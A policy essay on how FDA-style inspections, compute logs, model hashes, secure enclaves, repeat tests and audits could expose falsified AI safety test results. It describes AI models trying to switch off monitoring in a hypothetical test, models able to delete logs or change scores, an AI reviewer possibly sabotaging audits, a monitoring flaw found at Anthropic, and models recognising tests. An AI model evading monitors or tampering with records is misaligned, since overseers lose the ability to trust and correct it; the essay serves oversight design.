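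New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect at the start of 2027. The RAISE Act applies to developers with more than $500 million in revenue and sets fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster calls the Illinois law the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

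| Law | Status in December 2026 | What developers must do | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | In force | Publish frameworks and risk summaries; report critical incidents within 15 days | The Attorney General can sue; no compulsory audit |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | Publish frameworks; report critical incidents within 72 hours | The state can seek fines; no compulsory audit |
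| Illinois SB 315 | Starts at the beginning of 2027 | Duties similar to California's | Independent auditors, every year from 2028 |
| EU AI Act | Powers over general-purpose models in use since August 2026 | Test the most powerful models, reduce their risks, report serious incidents | The European Commission can demand documents and test models |
| US SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Would make developers liable for some unintended actions by their models | Government evaluators inside the companies |

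Only the European Commission already has powers that resemble an inspector's. It can demand documents and information from the developer of a general-purpose model. If these are not enough to judge whether the developer is complying, or if the Commission is investigating a serious risk, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for access to the source code. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Grounds for a fine include refusing access and supplying incorrect or misleading information. For the largest developers, the European fine could be hundreds of times as large as California's.

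In the United States, an evaluator still needs the company's permission to enter. The SAFE AI Act would change that, but it had only one Republican backer in early December, and most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). In his letter, Blumenthal promoted the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require independent audits.

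Illinois's audits will come sooner, but their usefulness will depend on what the auditors are allowed to see. An auditor who reads only the finished reports could miss false information, as the consultant at American Therapeutics did.

### Employees who speak up

A chemist at Able Laboratories and an engineer at Ranbaxy told the FDA what its inspectors had missed. Employees of AI companies have sought protection for similar disclosures since at least June 2024, when current and former OpenAI and Google DeepMind staff published an open letter. OpenAI responded that it already had an anonymous "integrity hotline" and a safety committee, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024). Two members of Congress, Warren and Trahan, later asked the company to explain its whistleblower protections, saying its public comments did not match reports of its actions.

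SB 53 now protects some of these people in California, namely employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not punish them for reporting a violation of the act, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. They can report to the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager, or a colleague with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel. The list of recipients does not include journalists or outside evaluators such as METR.

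That gap mattered in the autumn of 2026, when OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the dismissals on 1 October and said they were over the alleged sharing of confidential information with an outside safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026). A week later, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies denying that they had mishandled sensitive information.

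OpenAI defended the dismissals the next day, saying a "thorough investigation" had found that the three researchers "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", as quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

The researchers gave a more detailed account. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), Korbak reported being told that the reason for the firing was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to ensure AI systems can still be monitored. The letter said Balesni had carefully removed sensitive details before sharing material. Balesni believed OpenAI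 had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

These accounts do not entirely contradict each other. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator could still share something company policy forbids, and a company could enforce that policy more strictly against people it finds inconvenient. OpenAI has not said publicly what information the three shared, so outsiders cannot judge which happened. The uncertainty alone could make other employees more careful about what they tell evaluators, who have often had to rely on staff to explain the data.

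Former employees can speak more freely about their concerns, but they no longer see new records. Jacob Coxon quit Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (Straits Times, 2026) reported that he would testify to the city council on 5 October at the request of its speaker, Julie Menin, who had urged AI whistleblowers to come forward. His warning was about the race to build more powerful AI, and neither he nor the three researchers dismissed by OpenAI alleged faked test results. The researchers' letter urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors work inside the company.

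## Which inspection methods could expose false AI test results

FDA inspectors usually proved a report false by comparing it with evidence its authors had not prepared for them, such as a gate log, a refrigerator full of samples or an engineer's account. AI developers hold similar evidence, but most outsiders see only the finished report. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates a developer's unchecked results as giving "very little confidence" on their own.

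### An invented report of 500 runs

In a hypothetical case, a developer reports that it ran a test 500 times on version 7 of its model, which it is about to release, and that the model tried to switch off its monitoring software in five runs, or 1%. An inspector obtains the computing log, which engineers keep to share out the company's machines, and finds that it lists 800 runs of the test.

| Runs in the log | Model | In the developer's report? | Attempts to switch off monitoring |
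|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | Version 6 | Yes | 2 |
| 300 | Version 7 | Yes | 3 |
| 300 | Version 7 | No | 27 |

All 500 transcripts behind the report are genuine, but 200 of them came from an older model, and the developer left out half the runs of the new model, version 7. Version 7 misbehaved in 30 of its 600 runs, or 5%, which is five times the reported rate.

The log alone would not prove deception, because the missing runs might have crashed or had setup errors. To find out, the inspector needs those runs' transcripts, the stored models, and an explanation from whoever chose the 500.

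### Matching runs to computing logs

The engineers who keep the computing log, like the guards at Ranbaxy's Batamandi unit, have no reason to make it agree with the test report. The log could also expose runs that never happened. If each run needs eight chips for an hour, 500 runs take 4,000 chip-hours. If the log shows only 1,000, the developer can have completed at most 125 runs. Par's raw material records exposed its exaggerated batch size in the same way.

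In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose compute accounting, which means tracking a company's computing power to check that the company used it as it said. They want this mainly to reveal large hidden training runs. They warn that it is technically difficult and that less thorough audits will have to take the company's figures on trust. A safety test would usually be harder to find than a training run because it uses much less computing power.

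Companies may also lack good logs. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR found differences in how thoroughly developers track their internal computing. A developer that owns its machines controls both the log and the report, so a bill from an outside cloud provider would be stronger evidence.

### Keeping the version that was tested

Since 1993 the FDA has required the laboratory, not the drug company, to keep samples of the drugs volunteers took. Few AI developers would give an outsider a copy of their most valuable model, but they could hand over its hash, a short code calculated from the model's file that changes if the file is changed. If the developer in the example had handed over the hash of version 7 before testing, the inspector could tell that 200 runs had not used that version.

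That works only if the record of which model ran is reliable. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes running the test inside protected hardware, which would issue a signed statement linking the result to the hashes of the model and the test.

*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of a commercial Google model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, in a secure enclave, which encrypts its memory so that even the computer's operator can't read it. Google supplied the model, and a nonprofit auditor called AVERI supplied questions that no model had seen before. The enclave was meant to keep the questions from Google and the model from AVERI. Its chip signs a hash of the software it is running, and both sides check the hash before sending in anything secret.

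AVERI still had to trust Google to some extent, because it could not inspect all of the code that ran the model and because Google's own services signed and verified the statement about the software. The test also used only one specialised chip, but the largest models need many.

A stored model is not always enough to reproduce a result. Developers surround a model with instructions, filters and tools, and Brundage and colleagues point out that small changes to these can greatly alter its behaviour, so the retained sample would have to include them. Someone also has to keep the model in working order, because an inspector can't run a model from its hash alone. METR could not run the model that OpenAI had deactivated.

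### Complete transcripts and repeat tests

The inspector in the example needs all 800 transcripts and their scores. If the developer hands over only the 500 it reported, those records will support its figure of 1%. At Sun Pharma's Karkhadi plant, a laboratory computer reused the names of deleted files, which hid the gaps. AI test software could make missing runs visible by numbering every run automatically and saving it where the testing team can't edit it.

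The AI models must not be able to edit the records either. A model that can run commands may be able to delete a log, change a score or disguise what it did, even if the developer is honest. The safest record would therefore come from software the model cannot access.

Inspectors may have too many transcripts to read. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) suggests letting an AI system screen a company's code, experiment logs and documents and report only possible violations to human inspectors. This would protect trade secrets, but the inspectors would have to be sure the system was competent, had not been tricked, and was not sabotaging the review.

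Tests are clearly easier to repeat on an AI model than on a drug. A drug company needs new volunteers and fresh blood samples to repeat a bioequivalence test. An inspector with the exact copy of version 7 could run it another 200 times. If the reported rate of 1% were right, the inspector would expect about two attempts to switch off monitoring. At the true rate of 5%, the inspector would expect ten, and a model with a 1% rate would produce ten or more in fewer than one in 20,000 such checks. A check of only 20 runs could miss the problem, because a model with a 5% rate would make no attempts in 36% of such checks.

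A repeat test checks the result, though, not how the developer got it. A developer that invented all 500 transcripts but guessed the right rate would pass. Most of Ranbaxy's tablets passed the FDA's tests even though the company had falsified the dates in its stability reports.

### Interviews, tips and surprise visits

Paul Vogel advised Par to question the people behind the records, and that advice applies here too. The inspector in the example would separately question the engineer who started the runs and the person who wrote the report. If the 300 missing runs had really failed for technical reasons, both should know, and someone should have written it down at the time.

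Charnock and colleagues recommend that evaluators work inside the company with the same access as its own safety staff, so they can check what people say against systems and documents. In March 2026 one METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic trying to get past its monitoring of internal AI agents. Changing one setting made the monitoring system treat an agent's activity as something it did not need to watch. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without detailed knowledge of the company's systems. But Charnock and colleagues warn that employees may choose their words carefully around evaluators or move sensitive conversations elsewhere.

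An insider's tip could save weeks of searching. Dinesh Thakur told the FDA where in Ranbaxy to look, but inspectors still had to fly to India to find the samples. An employee of an AI company could name the folder that holds the missing runs, and an inspector with access to the system could open it within minutes. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying bounties to whistleblowers who reveal computing that a company has not accounted for.

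Surprise could matter even more in AI than in drugs, because an employee can delete files in seconds from another building, while Ranbaxy could not easily get rid of hundreds of refrigerated samples. An unannounced visit loses most of its benefit if the inspector has to wait a day for a password, so inspectors should start by copying the logs. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers surprise visits to data centres possible with existing technology but labour-intensive.

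Companies can also stage what inspectors see. In 2026, prosecutors charged three men linked to the server maker Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle AI chips to China. One of them posed as an assistant from the site's local law firm during an inspection, according to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026). The paper recommends that companies submit their representatives' names and credentials in advance, so that inspectors can check who is showing them around. For a surprise visit, inspectors would need that list already on file.

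Inspectors who are always on site don't need to rely on surprise visits. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has stationed full-time inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. Charnock and colleagues want a continuous presence at AI companies too, with detailed public reports at least every three months. They acknowledge that evaluators may lose their independence if they stay too long, and suggest that the evaluators' colleagues based elsewhere review their findings.

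### After a false statement

Under an AI version of the FDA's integrity policy, a developer caught hiding 300 runs could no longer rely on any of its test reports until an independent expert had checked them.

Brundage and colleagues propose that if a company refuses access without a good reason, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial auditors do. This would have helped the FDA when Ranbaxy withheld its consultant's audits.

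The FDA's policy was powerful because Ranbaxy wanted approvals that the agency could withhold. AI developers don't need an American regulator's approval to release a model. An auditor who distrusts a developer can't stop a release but can publish their doubts, and customers or insurers might act on them.

### Where AI differs from drugs

A generic drug maker has to meet a fixed statistical standard, and an inspector can check its methods against a written protocol. AI testing has no such standard. *An FDA for AI* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) described evaluation practices for the most advanced models as largely unstandardised. A developer that stops each test attempt after an hour, or leaves out awkward runs, may not have broken any rule.

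An industry-wide standard could take years to agree on, but each developer could write down its own plan before testing. The plan would state the model version, the number of runs, the time limit, the scoring method and the acceptable reasons for leaving out a run. With such a plan, the 300 missing runs in the example would be a clear departure from it rather than a matter of opinion.

Another difference, which is harder to fix, is that a model may behave differently if it recognises a test, while a tablet dissolves the same way whether or not a chemist is watching. During one stage of training OpenAI's o3, the share of cases in which the model mentioned that it might be in a test rose from 2% to over 20%, according to research cited by Charnock and colleagues. They also report that Anthropic's automated tests found no severe misalignment in a model that was strongly inclined to join a simulated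 version of the Hugging Face attack.

In such cases the result would be misleading even if every record matched and every repeat test gave the same answer. The inspection methods used on drug companies can show whether a developer reported its test honestly, but not whether the test measured the right thing.

AI models also change much faster than drugs. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. The FDA took three years to ban imports from two Ranbaxy plants, and an AI developer might replace its model several times in that period. Inspectors could still punish a false report about an old model, but they would be too late to protect the people who had used it.

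### Arguments over an FDA for AI

Carpenter and Ezell define FDA-style regulation as compulsory testing plus the power to refuse approval. They argue it works for drugs because the regulator can identify the product, can see that a test is taking place, and knows which harms to look for. With AI, a customer can modify a model after the regulator has examined it, or a developer may run tests that the regulator never sees. In their view, the biggest obstacles are enforcing the rules on testing and development, and the lack of well-established signs that a model could cause a catastrophe.

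They don't conclude that an FDA for AI is impossible. The FDA's own powers developed over decades, and even now it doesn't get all the evidence it asks for. They cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, whose makers had agreed to 85 follow-up studies. Five years later the companies had fulfilled 26 of those commitments.

The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safe before sale* (2023) is more favourable. Based partly on interviews with 20 experts, it recommends that developers of general-purpose models prove to a regulator that the models are safe before release, and that outside auditors check them. It points out that the FDA agrees test protocols with companies in advance and can inspect their data at will. *Certified Safe* (2024) also calls for serious consideration of an approval system. In October 2026 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called for one modelled on the FDA (Shibu, *He Helped Create Modern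 AI*, 2026).

AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) takes no position on whether the United States needs a new agency. It argues that the FDA's approach fits specific uses of AI better than the general models underneath them, because the possible harms of general models are too varied to list in advance. But it says that requiring FDA-style documentation would already be a major improvement. This may be the most useful part of the FDA's approach for catching false results, because inspectors can't compare records that a company wasn't required to keep.

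Opponents fear that approval would slow progress. AI Now quotes Adam Thierer and Neil Chilson, who called a package of proposals that included licensing a "dangerous regulatory recipe for technological stagnation". In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) objects to a regulator under White House control and prefers independent standards and audits. Another option is a body like FINRA, through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* reported in July 2026 that the industry and the administration might soon agree on one.

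The drug cases only partly support the advocates. The FDA could already refuse approval when Bolar and Ranbaxy deceived it. That power gave companies a reason to cooperate once inspectors had found something, but also a reason to cheat.

### Audits that allow for deception

Brundage and colleagues sort AI audits into four levels, according to how much the auditor has to take on trust.

| Level | Access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss | Estimated cost |
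|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few weeks or months, mostly testing the model from outside | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal | Any intentional concealment | $300,000–600,000 |
| 2 | Months, with internal documents, test logs and interviews | Carelessness, selective reporting of good results | Sophisticated fraud, problems outside the sample | $1 million or more |
| 3 | Several years, with authority to examine anything | Most concealment, large hidden training runs | Collusion, tampering with the monitoring system | Several million dollars a year |
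| 4 | Continuous, with several independent teams and unannounced visits | Deliberate deception, including small hidden runs | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

At level 2, auditors would repeat a sample of the company's own tests. They could catch the hypothetical developer if the sample happened to include its report on version 7. If the developer had also forged the computing log and the transcripts to match, the auditors would probably need level 3 or 4.

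Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. As they describe them, neither level is likely to expose a company that sets out to deceive. In January 2026 they judged levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible, but thought that with enough early investment level 3 might be ready in early 2027 and level 4 late that year.

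### Cost, secrecy, expertise and capture

The Ada Lovelace Institute warns that high compliance costs could drive out smaller developers and strengthen the largest ones. It suggests lighter rules for companies with fewer users. Cost is a weaker objection to auditing large companies. A $1 million audit would be 0.2% of $500 million, the annual revenue at which California's strictest duties begin. Staff time and delays would add to the cost.

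Secrecy is a more serious concern, because an inspector who sees a developer's methods could take that knowledge to a competitor. In the 1990s the American drug industry lobbied against inspections under the treaty banning biological weapons because it feared losing trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). Yet drug companies were already letting the FDA into their plants. Charnock and colleagues suggest that AI evaluators use company laptops, leave sensitive material on site, and wait before joining a competitor.

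Developers may also fear that an audit report could be used against them in court. Charnock and colleagues cite a case in which a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. They note that voluntary inspections could leave companies that cooperate at greater legal risk than those that refuse. Compulsory inspections would remove that disadvantage.

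AI also has few qualified inspectors. By comparison, Carpenter and Ezell counted more than 60,000 bank examiners working for American government agencies in 2022. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting them hire specialists for areas such as security and biology. That would take time, and AI developers compete to hire the same people. Even the FDA, with decades of experience, has struggled to keep its drug investigators.

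An inspector who depends on the industry for money may be lenient with it. AI Now objects that the FDA has to account for its budget to the companies whose fees pay for its reviews. The Ada Lovelace Institute still wants AI developers to pay compulsory fees, because it thinks regulators can't be independent without the money. Both arguments have merit, but a fee that every developer must pay is safer than one that a company can withdraw. PharmaKinetics gave in to Bolar because Bolar could take its business elsewhere. Brundage and colleagues want someone other than the audited company to pay for audits at level 3 and above.
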